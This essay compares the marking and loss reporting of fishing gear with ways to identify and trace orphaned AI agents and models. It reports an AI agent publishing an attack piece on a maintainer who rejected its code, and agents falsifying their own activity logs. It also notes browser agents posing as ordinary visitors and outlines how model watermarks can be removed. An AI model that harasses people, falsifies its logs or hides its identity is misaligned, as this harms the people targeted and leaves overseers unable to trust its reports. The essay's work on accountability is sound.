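A model's weights don't wear out as a net does, and they will give the same answers in twenty years if someone still has software that can run them. But the model's knowledge becomes outdated, it may recommend software with flaws discovered since its training, and people share new ways around its safeguards. Most users eventually switch to better models. Those who stay may do so because the old one is cheap and is built deep into a product that works.

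Download counts are a poor measure of how many users a released model still has. One user's automated system can add thousands of downloads by fetching the model every time it restarts, while a bank that downloaded the file once and runs it a million times a day adds only one. Downloads of a derivative model published under a new name don't count towards the original. A model that is no longer downloaded could therefore still be running in many products.

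Most of those products have someone in charge who can stop using the model if they learn that something is wrong with it, just as a fishing crew can stop using an old net whose maker has closed. When an orphaned agent runs an unmaintained model on its own computer, no one is responsible for either the agent or the model. Two of the usual ways a forgotten agent stops are also ruled out, because there is no model bill to go unpaid and no developer can retire the version it uses.

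## Marks that lead back to an owner

Someone who hauls up an old net or finds an unknown agent placing orders on their website needs to know whom to call. Fisheries authorities have tried to solve this by having fishers mark their gear. The main international standard is FAO's *Voluntary Guidelines on the Marking of Fishing Gear* (2019), which FAO's member states endorsed in July 2018.

### What goes on a mark

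A mark in FAO's sense can identify the person or organisation ultimately responsible for the gear, or it can show that there is gear in the water, how much and of what kind. A fisheries officer can use a number painted on a buoy to identify who is responsible, and a passing skipper can see from a flag on the buoy that there is gear in the water.

The authority gives each owner a unique mark to put on all their gear. If the gear belongs to a registered vessel, the mark should match the vessel's registration. A cooperative that shares its gear may use a common mark, but it should number the pieces where it can and log their locations. FAO suggests making marking a condition of new fishing licences, so that an authority can withhold them from fishers who don't comply.

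FAO's practical manual, *Voluntary Guidelines on the Marking of Fishing Gear* (Einarsson, He and Lansley, 2023), recommends starting the mark with a three-letter country code, because a local boat number may mean nothing to someone who finds the gear abroad. An identifier for the vessel comes next, followed where useful by the year, a code for the type of gear and a phone number or email address. The best identifier is the ship number issued under a scheme of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, because it stays the same when a vessel's name, flag or owner changes, but most small boats don't have one.

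Fishers can paint the mark on a float, weld it to a trawl door, stamp it on a metal ring like those put on birds' legs, or have it printed on tape inside a rope. Radio tags can be as small as a grain of rice. But the manual treats electronic tags and QR codes as extras, since a finder should be able to read the mark without equipment. A finder can also often guess a missing letter, whereas a damaged QR code may give no information.

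| Gear | Where the manual recommends marks |
|---|---|
| Gillnets | Buoys and their ropes, anchors, the top rope of each net within 30 cm of its end, both ends of each weighted bottom rope |
| Pots | Buoys at both ends of a string, and a corner or side panel of each pot |
| Longlines | Buoys and their ropes, the main line every 50 to 100 m, the weights or a point near the hooks |
| Trawls | Upper wing ends, the first belly panel, the bag that holds the catch, the trawl doors |
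| Purse seines | Buoys, and the ends and centre of the top and bottom ropes |
| Drifting FADs | The buoy, the raft, and the top and bottom of the hanging tail |

These recommendations go well beyond what most countries require. Einarsson and colleagues note that existing laws usually require marks only on surface buoys, and that rules for marking the nets, lines or pots themselves are still uncommon. Gear often goes missing because its buoy has come off, so a rule that covers only buoys can leave the lost gear unmarked.

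A badly designed mark can cause losses. A tag can catch in the meshes of a gillnet while the crew is setting or hauling it, tear off a piece of netting and endanger the people on deck.

### Why marking starts with a risk assessment

FAO recommends marking every type of gear unless the authority decides otherwise, normally after a risk assessment. A quick yes-or-no check comes first and can exempt simple hand-held gear. For everything else, the authority estimates how severe and how likely the harm from not having a marking system could be, then combines these into a score and a risk category. It considers damage to wildlife and habitats, money lost to ghost fishing or illegal fishing, safety at sea and the effect on fishing itself. It also considers whether fishers can afford the marks and whether the state can run the system. FAO tested the method in Grenada before publishing a fuller version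 as a supplement, *Voluntary guidelines on the marking of fishing gear* (2023).

One reason to begin this way is that fisheries vary widely. A rule strict enough for drifting gillnets would be far too strict for spearfishing, and a country with few inspectors has to choose where to send them.

The assessment measures the risk from missing marks, which can differ from the risk from lost gear. That distinction would be useful for AI. An agent that spends money through a company bank account may be dangerous, but another identifier would add little because the bank already knows whose account it is. A mark would add much more for an agent that posts under an invented name, even though that agent may do less damage.

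### The attempt to make marking compulsory

FAO's guidelines are voluntary. IMO, which oversees MARPOL, agreed in 2018 to consider making marks compulsory, and in 2022 its marine environment committee agreed in principle to write a requirement into Annex V. It chose a goal-based rule, which sets out what marks must achieve and leaves each country to decide how. According to FiskerForum, the work consisted of an amendment to the treaty and a circular to promote marking in the meantime.

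Regional bodies have also struggled to agree on marking rules. Members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, for example, could not agree on one in 2019 (IOTC, 2023).

The EU, Canada and Vanuatu prepared an amendment for an IMO meeting in February 2026. The November 2025 draft, in the European Commission's *Union submission to the 13th session of the International Maritime Organization's Sub-Committee* (2025), would add a regulation 10.7 requiring fishers to mark gear "adequately and effectively", so that others can identify its owner and the vessel or operator using it. It would also change regulation 7.1.3 so that a crew could claim accidental loss only if the lost gear was marked this way.

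The second change would make the ban on dumping easier to enforce, because inspectors could do part of the work in port by checking the nets on deck. Under the draft, a skipper with unmarked nets would know before sailing that losing one by accident would be an offence.

But someone who finds an unmarked net still can't tell who owns it. The owner would be penalised only if an inspector had seen the net earlier or the skipper reported the loss, and a skipper with unmarked gear would have a new reason not to report it. The draft also keeps the exception for gear that a crew releases for safety, so a crew that cuts away an unmarked net in a storm could still use that defence, even though it had broken the marking rule.

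Norway and Canada had objected in earlier papers to IMO that it is unreasonable to expect marks on every individual piece of gear. Under the manual's advice, for example, a 50-kilometre longline would need a mark every 50 to 100 metres, or 500 to 1,000 marks, not counting marks on the hooks.

The goal-based approach is meant to answer the objection about quantity, and Canada is now one of the draft's sponsors. Regulation 10.7 sets no number of marks and no single method, so a country could require numbered pots in one fishery and coloured rope in another. This deals with the objection, but it leaves countries much room to decide what "adequately" means. A country could decide that a marked buoy is enough, and then the netting's owner could not be identified once the buoy came off. A reasonable compromise would be to mark each unit that tends to go missing whole, such as a pot or a single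 net in a string, and leave hooks unmarked.

The February meeting approved a draft circular promoting FAO's guidelines. IMO (2026) mentions no decision on the treaty amendment in its meeting summary. On 1 May 2026 the marine environment committee adopted a new action plan, printed in IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-fourth session* (2026). The plan commits IMO to "develop mandatory goal-based measures" for marking gear, and its measures should be complete by 2030. This commitment is firmer than the one in the 2018 plan, where the wording was only "consider", but there is still no global rule.

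It is less clear whether compulsory marks would reduce losses. The European Commission argues in its draft that they would discourage deliberate dumping and encourage reporting, but it gives no data on either effect. Its figures concern the size of the problem, and it uses the 2019 estimates even though it also cites the 2022 study, which found much lower rates. The effect on dumping is plausible, since a crew is less likely to throw away a net with its boat's number on it. But marks don't prevent a net from snagging on a wreck and being lost. They then help only if someone finds the net and can return it or learn which fishery it came from.

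### Rafts that outlast their buoys

The satellite buoys on drifting fish aggregating devices are among the most advanced marks in fishing. They send the owner the raft's position and an echo-sounder estimate of how many fish have gathered underneath. Each buoy has an identity code, but the raft usually has no tag, according to Einarsson and colleagues.

This works as long as the owner wants the raft. The satellite connection costs money, and a raft that has drifted away from the fishing grounds no longer earns any, so the owner has good reason to end the subscription. The buoy then stops transmitting, perhaps just when an island state wants to know whose raft is heading for its reef. If the buoy is still attached, someone who reaches the raft may find a code printed on the case. But if another crew has replaced the buoy with its own, the code leads to that crew instead of the one that launched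 the raft.

FAO's guidelines allow the physical mark to be on either the raft or the buoy. The later manual recommends marking both, along with the tail that hangs below, and recommends that crews who take over a raft add their own mark and keep the original. An authority could then ask both companies about the raft, but it would still have to decide which one is responsible. FAO advises authorities to settle in advance who counts as a raft's operator and when a raft counts as abandoned. Four tuna commissions already require marks on these devices, but it isn't clear what kind.

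The lesson for agents is to keep the owner's details somewhere that doesn't depend on the owner's payments. If an agent's only identification is a web page its deployer rents by the month, the page will disappear when the deployer stops paying, even though the agent may still be running.

### How an identifier for an agent works

An agent's account name tells it apart from other agents but says nothing reliable about who runs it. To link the two, someone has to check the deployer's identity and vouch for it. This usually involves a digital certificate, a short statement with a signature that others can check for forgery. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, describe a common arrangement with four parties:

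1. An issuer, which could be an employer, a bank or a company that checks passports, establishes who the deployer is and signs the certificate.
2. The holder, meaning the agent or its deployer, keeps the certificate and a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have.
3. A verifier, such as an online shop, asks for identification. The agent sends the certificate and uses the private key to prove that it is the rightful holder.
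4. The verifier looks in a registry, which lists the issuers' public keys and any certificates they have revoked.

Lin and colleagues object that a key proves only that someone has the key. A thief who copies it can pass for the agent, and a deployer can swap the program behind it for another. They propose a system called BAID and illustrate it with a buyer's agent ordering a laptop from a merchant's agent. The buyer's agent first checks a biometric feature of its user, such as a fingerprint, so that nobody else can give it orders. A blockchain record links the agent to that user. When the merchant asks for identification, the agent also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the program now running is the one the user registered. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In their prototype, a verifier can check the proof in milliseconds.

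For orphaned agents, the biometric check could matter more than the cryptography. An agent that needed its owner's fingerprint for every job would stop when the owner died. But it could not do the jobs people most want to hand over, such as placing orders at six on a Monday morning. An agent that checks its owner only once, at the start, can keep running after the owner is gone, with a certificate that still names them correctly.

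### Registered agents with little behind them

The largest public trial of agent identifiers is on blockchains. A standard called ERC-8004, which went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, lets anyone register an agent without permission. A program on the blockchain issues a numbered token, and whoever registers the agent can attach a link to a file with the agent's name, abilities and contact addresses. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

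| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file that also declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations, or 7%, had a valid file that declared any service for others to use. Many of the rest seem to be placeholders created in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions produced almost half of all registrations. Most people who left the link empty never filled it in. Of those who did on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, more than nine in ten did so within a day.

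The first registrations were even emptier. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours. Of these, 2,144 had a link, and only 72 of the links led to readable data. Two of those 72 files had disappeared by the time Liu tried to archive them.

How long the information lasts depends on where people store it. On BNB Smart Chain, 81% of registrations store the file's contents in the link itself, so the contents last as long as the blockchain does. On Base, 27% point to an ordinary web address, which fails when someone stops paying for the site. But information stored on the blockchain can still list an agent as available long after the agent has stopped.

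Even a complete entry leads only to a wallet, whose owner can transfer the token. The wallet may also belong to a platform that registers agents for other people. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. A fishing cooperative with a common mark is supposed to keep a log of its gear, but ERC-8004 does not require the platform to record who runs each agent.

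ERC-8004 also lets customers rate an agent, but the ratings are too easy to fake to make up even partly for not knowing its owner. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation on Ethereum at about five cents, and less on the other two blockchains. They found signs of coordinated fake identities among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain.

### Agents that visit websites

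Most agents that people use to browse or shop have no blockchain token, so the sites they visit must recognise them in other ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. These agents appear to lack even an equivalent of the FAO mark that shows gear is in the water.

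A browser sends every site a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. The developers of seven agents published a stable string and the agent's network addresses so that sites could recognise it. Six agents used strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, which made them look like ordinary visitors.

A signature is stronger evidence than a line of text, which anyone can copy. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 that signed its requests. OpenAI signs each request with a private key, and the site checks the signature against OpenAI's published public key. The site can then complain to OpenAI, which knows the customer's account, though the signature doesn't tell the site which customer sent the agent.

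Staufer and colleagues relied on documents and did not test the agents, so some agents may identify themselves even if their developers haven't documented it. But developers have a reason not to mark their agents, because a site can block the agents it recognises. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant. Poachers have a similar reason to leave their nets unmarked, since a number on a net in a closed area is evidence against them.

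Inspecting fishing gear before it goes into the water avoids this problem. Similarly, a host could refuse to start an agent until its deployer supplies an identifier, and a site could refuse purchases from agents without one. Agents on private computers would avoid the host's check, but they would still need an identifier to buy from such a site.

### When the owner or the issuer disappears

Any of these identifiers can be accurate when someone issues it and useless a few years later.

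| Identifier | Where it leads | If the owner disappears | If the issuer disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on a pot | A licence holder or vessel, through the fisheries authority | The records name a past owner | Another authority has to take over the records |
| Certificate for a verified person | That person, through whoever checked their identity | It stays valid until it expires or the issuer revokes it | Nobody can revoke it, and the link to a name may be lost |
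| Signature on web requests | The company that runs the agent | The company still has the account details | The public key may go offline, and checks then fail |
| ERC-8004 token | A wallet address | The wallet stays on the list | The blockchain keeps the token, but linked files may vanish |

An identifier that names a past owner is still useful, because it tells a finder which employer, family or administrator to ask. Losing the issuer is worse, because it affects every agent whose certificate the issuer signed. If a site can no longer check which certificates the issuer has revoked, it must either turn all of those agents away or let them all in, including the ones whose keys have been stolen. Technology companies, unlike fisheries authorities, often go out of business, so any scheme for agents needs a plan for who inherits the issuer's records.

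### An agent with a name but no known owner

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent used a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun and appeared to run on OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, rejected the code. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that the project had received so much poor AI-written code that it now required a human who could show that they understood each change.

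The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh. It went through his earlier contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and accused him of selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Shambaugh's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes "an AI agent of unknown ownership". When The Decoder reported on the case, the agent was still active on GitHub and nobody had claimed responsibility.

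The agent had a name, an account and a blog, but none of them publicly identified its owner. Since OpenClaw usually runs on its user's own device, there may not have been a hosting company to ask. GitHub could have suspended the account. If the agent used a paid model, the model's provider would have known whose card it was charging, but Shambaugh could not see either company's records.

The Matplotlib case is weak evidence about orphaned agents, because outsiders can't tell whether an owner has gone or is keeping quiet. It does show the limits of screening contributions, since Matplotlib's rule kept out the agent's code but couldn't control what the agent posted on its own blog.

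### Marks inside models

People can delete a model's name and licence when they republish it, so developers have looked for marks that are part of the model itself. A company could use such a mark to identify the original model its product is derived from and learn which known faults to check for.

A watermark is a mark that the developer adds to a model on purpose. One kind is a secret pattern in the weights, which someone with the model file and the secret can detect. For another kind, the developer trains the model to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret phrase. Anyone who knows the phrase can then test a model through an ordinary chat window, without the model file.

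A fingerprint does not require adding anything to the model. An examiner compares the weights of a suspect model and the original, the internal numbers they produce when processing the same text, or their answers to unusual questions. Models that different developers trained from scratch tend to differ widely on these measures, while a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to the original.

Fine-tuning normally changes the weights only a little, so fingerprints based on them tend to survive it, as do many watermarks. Long retraining or merging with another model can erase a mark. People can also defeat marks deliberately. Someone who discovers the secret phrase can train the model to stop responding to it. Rearranging the model's internal units can make its weights look different without changing its answers, though some comparison methods allow for this. Someone can also train a new model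 on the old one's answers, and comparing the two models' weights will then not reveal the connection. Marks in models, like gear tags that a poacher can cut off, therefore work better with careless users than with determined ones.

For unmaintained models, fingerprints look more useful than watermarks. If only the developer knows the secret needed to check a watermark, nobody can check it after the developer has closed. If the developer publishes the secret, people would know what to remove. Checking a fingerprint requires only a copy of the original model, which thousands of people may have.

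Either kind of mark leads to the developer, not to whoever is running the model. Similarly, the maker's name and batch number that FAO would like manufacturers to put on new gear help trace a net's origin but not the boat that lost it. To find the person running a model, an investigator still needs an identifier for the agent or product built on it.

### The privacy objection

Marks also expose the people they identify. Buoys that reveal their position show rival skippers where the fish are. If an agent uses one permanent identifier everywhere, websites can combine its search for a divorce lawyer, donation to a political party and booking of a doctor's appointment into a profile of its owner. A central list of owners would be valuable to thieves, and to governments that want to know who is organising against them.

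One answer is to let everyone read the mark but let only some people look up the owner, as with a car's number plate. FAO defines an identifier as something that lets "the relevant authority" find out who is responsible, which doesn't require the public to know. It also tells authorities to consider the need to keep commercially sensitive information confidential when they require satellite buoys. Einarsson and colleagues suggest fitting drifting rafts with radio tags that only authorities with the right database could trace to an owner.

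With the zero-knowledge proofs that Lin and colleagues describe, a person could prove to a shop that they are over 18 and not under sanctions without giving a name. That is enough for the shop to decide whether to accept an order, but it helps someone trying to stop an orphaned agent only if the issuer has kept a record connecting the proof to a person and a court or regulator can open that record. The less an identifier reveals in public, the more tracing an owner depends on the issuer still existing.

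Another answer is to require fewer marks, deciding which agents need them through the kind of risk assessment that FAO recommends for gear. An agent that sorts its owner's photographs on a laptop needs no public identifier. The case for an identifier is stronger when an agent spends money or writes to strangers. The remaining requirements would still affect people with good reasons to publish anonymously through an agent. A site could accommodate them by accepting unmarked agents but limiting how often they post and barring them from making payments.

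## Registers, supply records and reports of loss

A number on a buoy identifies a person only if an authority keeps a list that connects the two. The list also has to be current, because boats change hands and licences lapse. The European Union's *On a Draft Resolution for a System of Fishing Gear Marking* (2026), written for the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, would require governments to keep gear-marking data in a system compatible with or linked to their licensing system. An officer could then look up a mark and find the current licence holder, if the licensing office had recorded the boat's last sale.

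Fisheries and Oceans Canada contacts the owner of recovered gear when it can identify one, and the owner can collect the gear or give it up. By January 2025 the department's ghost gear programme had retrieved 40,940 units, matched 4,925 of them (12%) to a fisher and returned 3,086, according to its *Data on lost and retrieved gear*. Some of the other 88% may have been lost before 2020, when the department made loss reports compulsory in all commercial fisheries.

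### The reporting chain at sea

Regulation 10.6 of MARPOL Annex V requires a ship's operator to report lost or discharged gear "that poses a significant threat to the marine environment or navigation". *Fishing gear reporting requirements*, by the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, explains that the report goes to the flag state, where the ship is registered, and to the coastal state in whose waters the loss happened. The report goes no further, and *Nothing Fishy About It*, a campaign briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, objects to the lack of an international store of such reports.

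The threshold is a weakness because a skipper can reasonably decide that one lost crab pot is no significant threat, even though millions of lost pots together are. IMO has agreed to extend the reporting duty to all losses from commercial fishing and to have flag states pass the data on. According to AMSA's *Discussions at the IMO*, the planned database is meant to show how much gear fishers lose and where, track trends, and help governments design measures against loss.

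A working group recommended the contents of the reports in IMO's *Follow-up Work Emanating from the Action Plan to Address Marine Plastic Litter* (2025).

| Subject | Mandatory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | Length, type | Name, and IMO number, registration or call sign |
| Event | Position, date, time and reason if known, any attempt at retrieval | |
| Gear | Type, description of the lost part, approximate quantity | Numbers on the tags |

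Every field that would directly identify the owner is voluntary. This suits a database meant for statistics, but someone who found a net could not rely on it to learn whose it was. The group also rejected a field for the percentage of gear lost, because skippers would then also have to report the total amount of gear in use. The database would therefore count losses without giving a loss rate, on which the 2019 and 2022 global estimates disagree widely.

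The group ran out of time to settle how to make the data anonymous and how it should reach IMO. The position of a lost pot, like that of a buoy, can reveal a fishing spot. In 2023 AMSA consulted on whether some details should be withheld from the flag state, the coastal state or IMO.

Progress since then has been slow. Australia proposed in 2026 that governments start sending loss data voluntarily with their annual MARPOL reports. IMO's marine environment committee referred the proposal to a sub-committee without deciding on it, and some delegations wanted the sub-committee to work on gear marking first. At the same meeting, the committee adopted an action plan that commits IMO only to "consider" making reports from flag states compulsory.

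The EU has a stricter rule. Under its 2009 fisheries control regulation, a master who cannot retrieve lost gear must inform the flag state within 24 hours, and the flag state informs the coastal state. The report must identify the owner and give the vessel's name and number, the type of gear, the time and position of the loss, and what the crew did to get the gear back. It is required even if the lost gear poses no significant threat.

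In 2018 the European Commission proposed moving reports of lost gear into electronic logbooks. Fisheries and Oceans Canada is instead removing the reporting option from electronic logbooks. Canadian fishers could use either the logbooks or a separate national system, and the department's *2026 Conditions of Licence* (2026) attributes confusion and inconsistent data to this arrangement. Either method could work on its own. Canadian fishers must report a loss within 24 hours of returning to port, and the same deadline applies when they recover gear they had reported lost.

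Shipping containers already have the complete reporting chain that fishing gear lacks. A master who loses containers must tell nearby ships, the nearest coastal state and the flag state, which must then report the loss to IMO. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *IMO publishes new Shipping rules in force from 1st January 2026*. Rules for containers probably developed faster because a floating container is an obvious danger to ships, and because cargo owners and insurers want to know what happened to it, whereas usually nobody asks a fisher about a missing pot.

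### Why losses go unreported

No one seems to have directly measured how well ships comply with regulation 10.6. The nearest evidence is in Drinkwin's *Reporting and retrieval of lost fishing gear* (2022), which surveyed developing countries in a project run by IMO and FAO. Of the 24 that answered the question about reporting, only 8 required fishers to report lost gear in any of their fisheries. Eleven countries required gear to be marked, so at least a few required marking but not reporting. The survey doesn't cover rich countries' fleets, but IMO's 2026 action plan includes a circular reminding governments to collect loss data from their vessels, which suggests that most don't already do so.

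A national law doesn't guarantee that fishers report lost gear either. From January 2020 to October 2024, Canadian fishers filed 20,135 reports covering 77,802 units of gear. Quebec accounted for 8,430 of the reports, and Newfoundland and Labrador for 234. Lobster and crab fisheries filed 98% of all reports. On the Pacific coast, crews retrieved 5,157 units, although fishers there had reported only 1,950 lost. Differences between fleets explain some of these gaps, and some of the retrieved gear was probably older than the reporting rule, but the gaps are large enough that under-reporting is likely.

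Fear of blame is one reason crews don't report lost gear. A report can lead authorities to ask whether the crew took the reasonable precautions that MARPOL's accident exception requires. Some delegations at IMO worried that even asking whether the crew had tried to retrieve the gear would discourage fishers from reporting. The working group kept the question but agreed that skippers need not explain why no attempt was made. Canada relies more on penalties. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Lost fishing gear form* warns that failing to provide the information can lead to the suspension or cancellation of a licence. But the authority can punish a crew for not reporting only if it learns of the loss some other way, for example when another crew brings in a tagged pot.

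Fishers also gain little from reporting. Canada mainly offers them the chance of getting their gear back, and it has returned about one unit for every 25 reported lost. FAO and the UN Environment Programme recommended economic incentives for loss reports in 2009. Recreational fishers may not know that they can report lost gear, a problem raised in Re:Fish's *ReFish Insights from Recreational Fishers on Lost Fishing Gear* (2026), which covers Sweden, Finland and Estonia. Reporting seems more worthwhile when someone acts on the report, and Drinkwin describes a programme in Puget Sound, on the US west coast, that sends divers to retrieve reported nets.

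### Gear logs and sales records

An authority can also learn about losses from records that fishers keep anyway. Under the 2026 action plan, IMO is considering a gear management plan for each vessel, which would include a log of the gear on board. If a boat left port with 300 pots, left 200 fishing at sea and came back with 94, an inspector could ask about the other six. The log would also supply the total that the planned IMO database lacks. A dishonest skipper could still hide a loss, because the skipper writes both the log and the loss report, but making the two agree takes more effort than leaving one form blank.

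FAO's marking guidelines also cover commercial traceability, which means tracking gear from its maker through its sale. If shops recorded each net's batch number and buyer, authorities would have a second way to find the owner after the mark had come off. But these records would identify only the first buyer, and fishers sell nets second-hand and patch them with pieces of other nets.

All regional tuna bodies limit how many drifting FADs with transmitting buoys a vessel may have, but none limits how many it may put in the water, according to *Global impacts of drifting fish aggregating devices on marine protected areas*. A crew can get back under its limit by switching off a buoy, which removes the raft from the count while it is still afloat. An agent register would have the same fault if it deleted an agent's entry when the owner left. The entry should stay until someone confirms that the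 agent has stopped.

### What an agent register would contain

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that names an owner for every agent. The owner states the agent's purpose in one line, the agent gets only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and it stops on a set date unless someone renews it. They compare this to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited control in writing and can be revoked by the giver. They also propose that a separate system log the agent's actions, because agents that OpenAI was evaluating in 2026 falsified their own activity logs.

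The purpose line may be the most useful part. An agent's instructions describe the job but often not the reason for it, so a successor who has only the instructions can't tell whether the job still needs doing. The pump manufacturer's entry might have read:

- **Owner:** the buyer, by name
- **Purpose:** keep enough seals in stock to build one particular pump
- **Permissions:** read the stock spreadsheet, order up to $4,000 of seals a week from one supplier
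- **Renewal date:** 1 July

Anyone who read this after the firm dropped the pump would have known to cancel the orders.

Who could keep such a register depends on where the agent works. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet, which has no central authority. Inside one company, the IT department can keep the register and refuse credentials to any agent that isn't on it. The operator of a shared marketplace could make registration a condition of entry. On the open internet nobody has that power, and a register that nobody checks can end up with mostly empty entries, as ERC-8004 has.

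When an agent changes owner, the new owner should have to accept it and rewrite its purpose line, which is hard to do without finding out what the agent is for. Until they accept, the register should list the previous owner's manager as responsible. It should also keep the old names with dates, so that an investigator looking into an order placed in March can see who was in charge then.

Companies can find stale and missing entries by comparing the register with records that other departments already keep. Payroll records show which agents' owners have left or changed jobs. Login records show which registered agents no longer run and which running agents have no entry. Bills for servers and models may reveal agents that IT did not know about.

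A company can compare two incomplete lists of its agents to estimate roughly how many are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch has tags. Suppose a company has 400 agents in its register and finds 300 through its bills, with 240 on both lists. The register then covers 80% of those 300. If it also covers 80% of all the company's agents, there are 400 / 0.8 = 500. The two lists together contain 460, so about 40 are on neither.

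That estimate is probably too low. The calculation assumes that an agent on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second, but a forgotten agent running an open-weight model on an old office computer would probably be missing from both.

### Official inventory rules

Official rules on inventories mostly cover AI systems as products or services rather than individual agents, and a company may run hundreds of agents on one system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework of 2023 includes keeping an inventory of AI systems. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, and it provides for an EU database of such systems. Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026, under which organisations should keep people accountable for what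 their agents do.

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms deal with out-of-date register entries. Providers of services that can influence public opinion have to file details of their algorithms with the government. They must update the filing within ten working days of a change and cancel it within twenty working days of ending the service. A similar rule for agents would work when a company closes a service in an orderly way, but less well when a bankrupt company has no staff left to file anything.

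None of these rules lets a website look up the owner of an agent that has just placed an order. Reid and colleagues say that controls depend on missing infrastructure, including agent identity standards.

### Records of which model came from which

A register can also list the model that each agent uses, but a model's name may not show what it was made from. Model-sharing sites partly solve this problem. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a model's base model and state whether the new one is a fine-tuned version, a compressed version, a small add-on or a merger of several models. The site uses these entries to build a family tree. If researchers find a fault in the original, they can use the tree to find and warn the people who published its descendants.

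The tree depends on what uploaders enter, and if one leaves the parent model blank, that model and everything derived from it are cut off from their ancestors. If 80% of uploaders (an invented figure) named the parent model, a chain of three steps would be complete only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Exact copies are easier to trace. A site can compute a hash for each file, a short code that depends on the file's entire contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so anyone can check whether a re-uploaded copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 matches the file that Runway deleted. Fine-tuning changes the file and therefore its hash, so an examiner then has to compare the models themselves.

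Records of who has an open model usually end at the download. The hosting site may record which account downloaded the file, but it can't track whether that person deleted it, gave it to a friend or built a product on it. Some developers make users log in and share their contact details first. This is the closest equivalent to a shop's record of who bought a net. It lets the developer warn those users, but not anyone who got the file from somebody else.

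Only deployers can record the last step in a model's supply, from the downloaded file to the product. A deployer could add the file's hash and source to the agent's register entry. If someone later announced a fault in the file, the deployer could search the register for the hash and find every agent that used the file.

### A loss report for an agent

The forms fishers use can be adapted fairly directly. The draft below combines fields from the Canadian forms and the IMO recommendations with a few that apply only to agents.

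| Field | What to enter for an agent | Equivalent for gear |
|---|---|---|
| Person reporting | Name, contact details, and whether they are the owner, a successor, a host or a stranger | Licence holder's details |
| Identity | Register number, account names, any wallet address | Tag numbers |
| Location | The host, server or device where it runs | Last known position |
| Last control | The date when someone last confirmed that they could stop it | Last date the gear was known to be there |
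| Part lost | The whole agent, or a part such as a copied key | Description of the lost part |
| Powers | What it can buy, send, change or delete, and up to what limit | Type and quantity of gear |
| Credentials | Each service it can use and the key's reference number, but never the key itself | None |
| Model | Provider and version, or the file's hash | None |
| Reason, if known | Owner left, password lost, intruder, bankruptcy | Reason for the loss |
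| Action taken | Keys cancelled, host or bank informed | Attempts at retrieval |
| Closure | Who confirmed that it stopped, when, and which credentials they cancelled | Retrieval report |

The powers field would help the recipient decide how urgent a report is. An agent that can spend $4,000 a week needs attention sooner than one that sorts photographs. Partial losses should be reported too, because a copied key can do harm even after the agent has stopped. Canada similarly widened its definition of lost gear in 2026 to include detached parts such as buoys and ropes.

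The closure field keeps reports of solved problems from piling up. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Retrieval of previously reported lost fishing gear form* has fields for tag numbers and last known position, which should let officials find the original report and close it.

The full report should go to whoever can stop the agent, usually its host, because they need to identify it. A public database could receive a version without names, accounts or wallet addresses, since counting losses doesn't require them.

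### Who would file one

Skippers learn that a fishing pot is missing when they return to haul it. Someone who has forgotten an AI agent has no routine reason to check on it, so they can't report it. Most useful reports would have to come from other people, such as a successor who finds an unexplained bill or a website owner who receives strange orders.

Some deployers know they have lost control of an agent, perhaps because they lost a password or an intruder changed it. A law could encourage them to report the loss by protecting them from liability for what the agent does after the report, and by making the host liable if it fails to act on the report. People report lost bank cards quickly partly because, in many countries, they are not liable for most of what a thief spends after the report. Deployers might abuse the protection by declaring an agent lost as soon as it made an expensive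 mistake. They would have little reason to do this if the protection excluded anything the agent did before the report and required deployers to hand over everything needed to stop it.

Reporting is more awkward for employees, because a report may reveal that they set up an agent without permission. If a company disciplines the first employee who admits this, others will probably not come forward. The administrator of a bankrupt company has more reason to report, since stopping agents cuts the bills, but may not know which of the company's programs are agents. A dead person's family may not know that the agent exists.

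The owner of a lost on-chain agent has the least reason to report the loss, because there may be no host who can suspend the agent, and a public report would expose an unguarded wallet to thieves.

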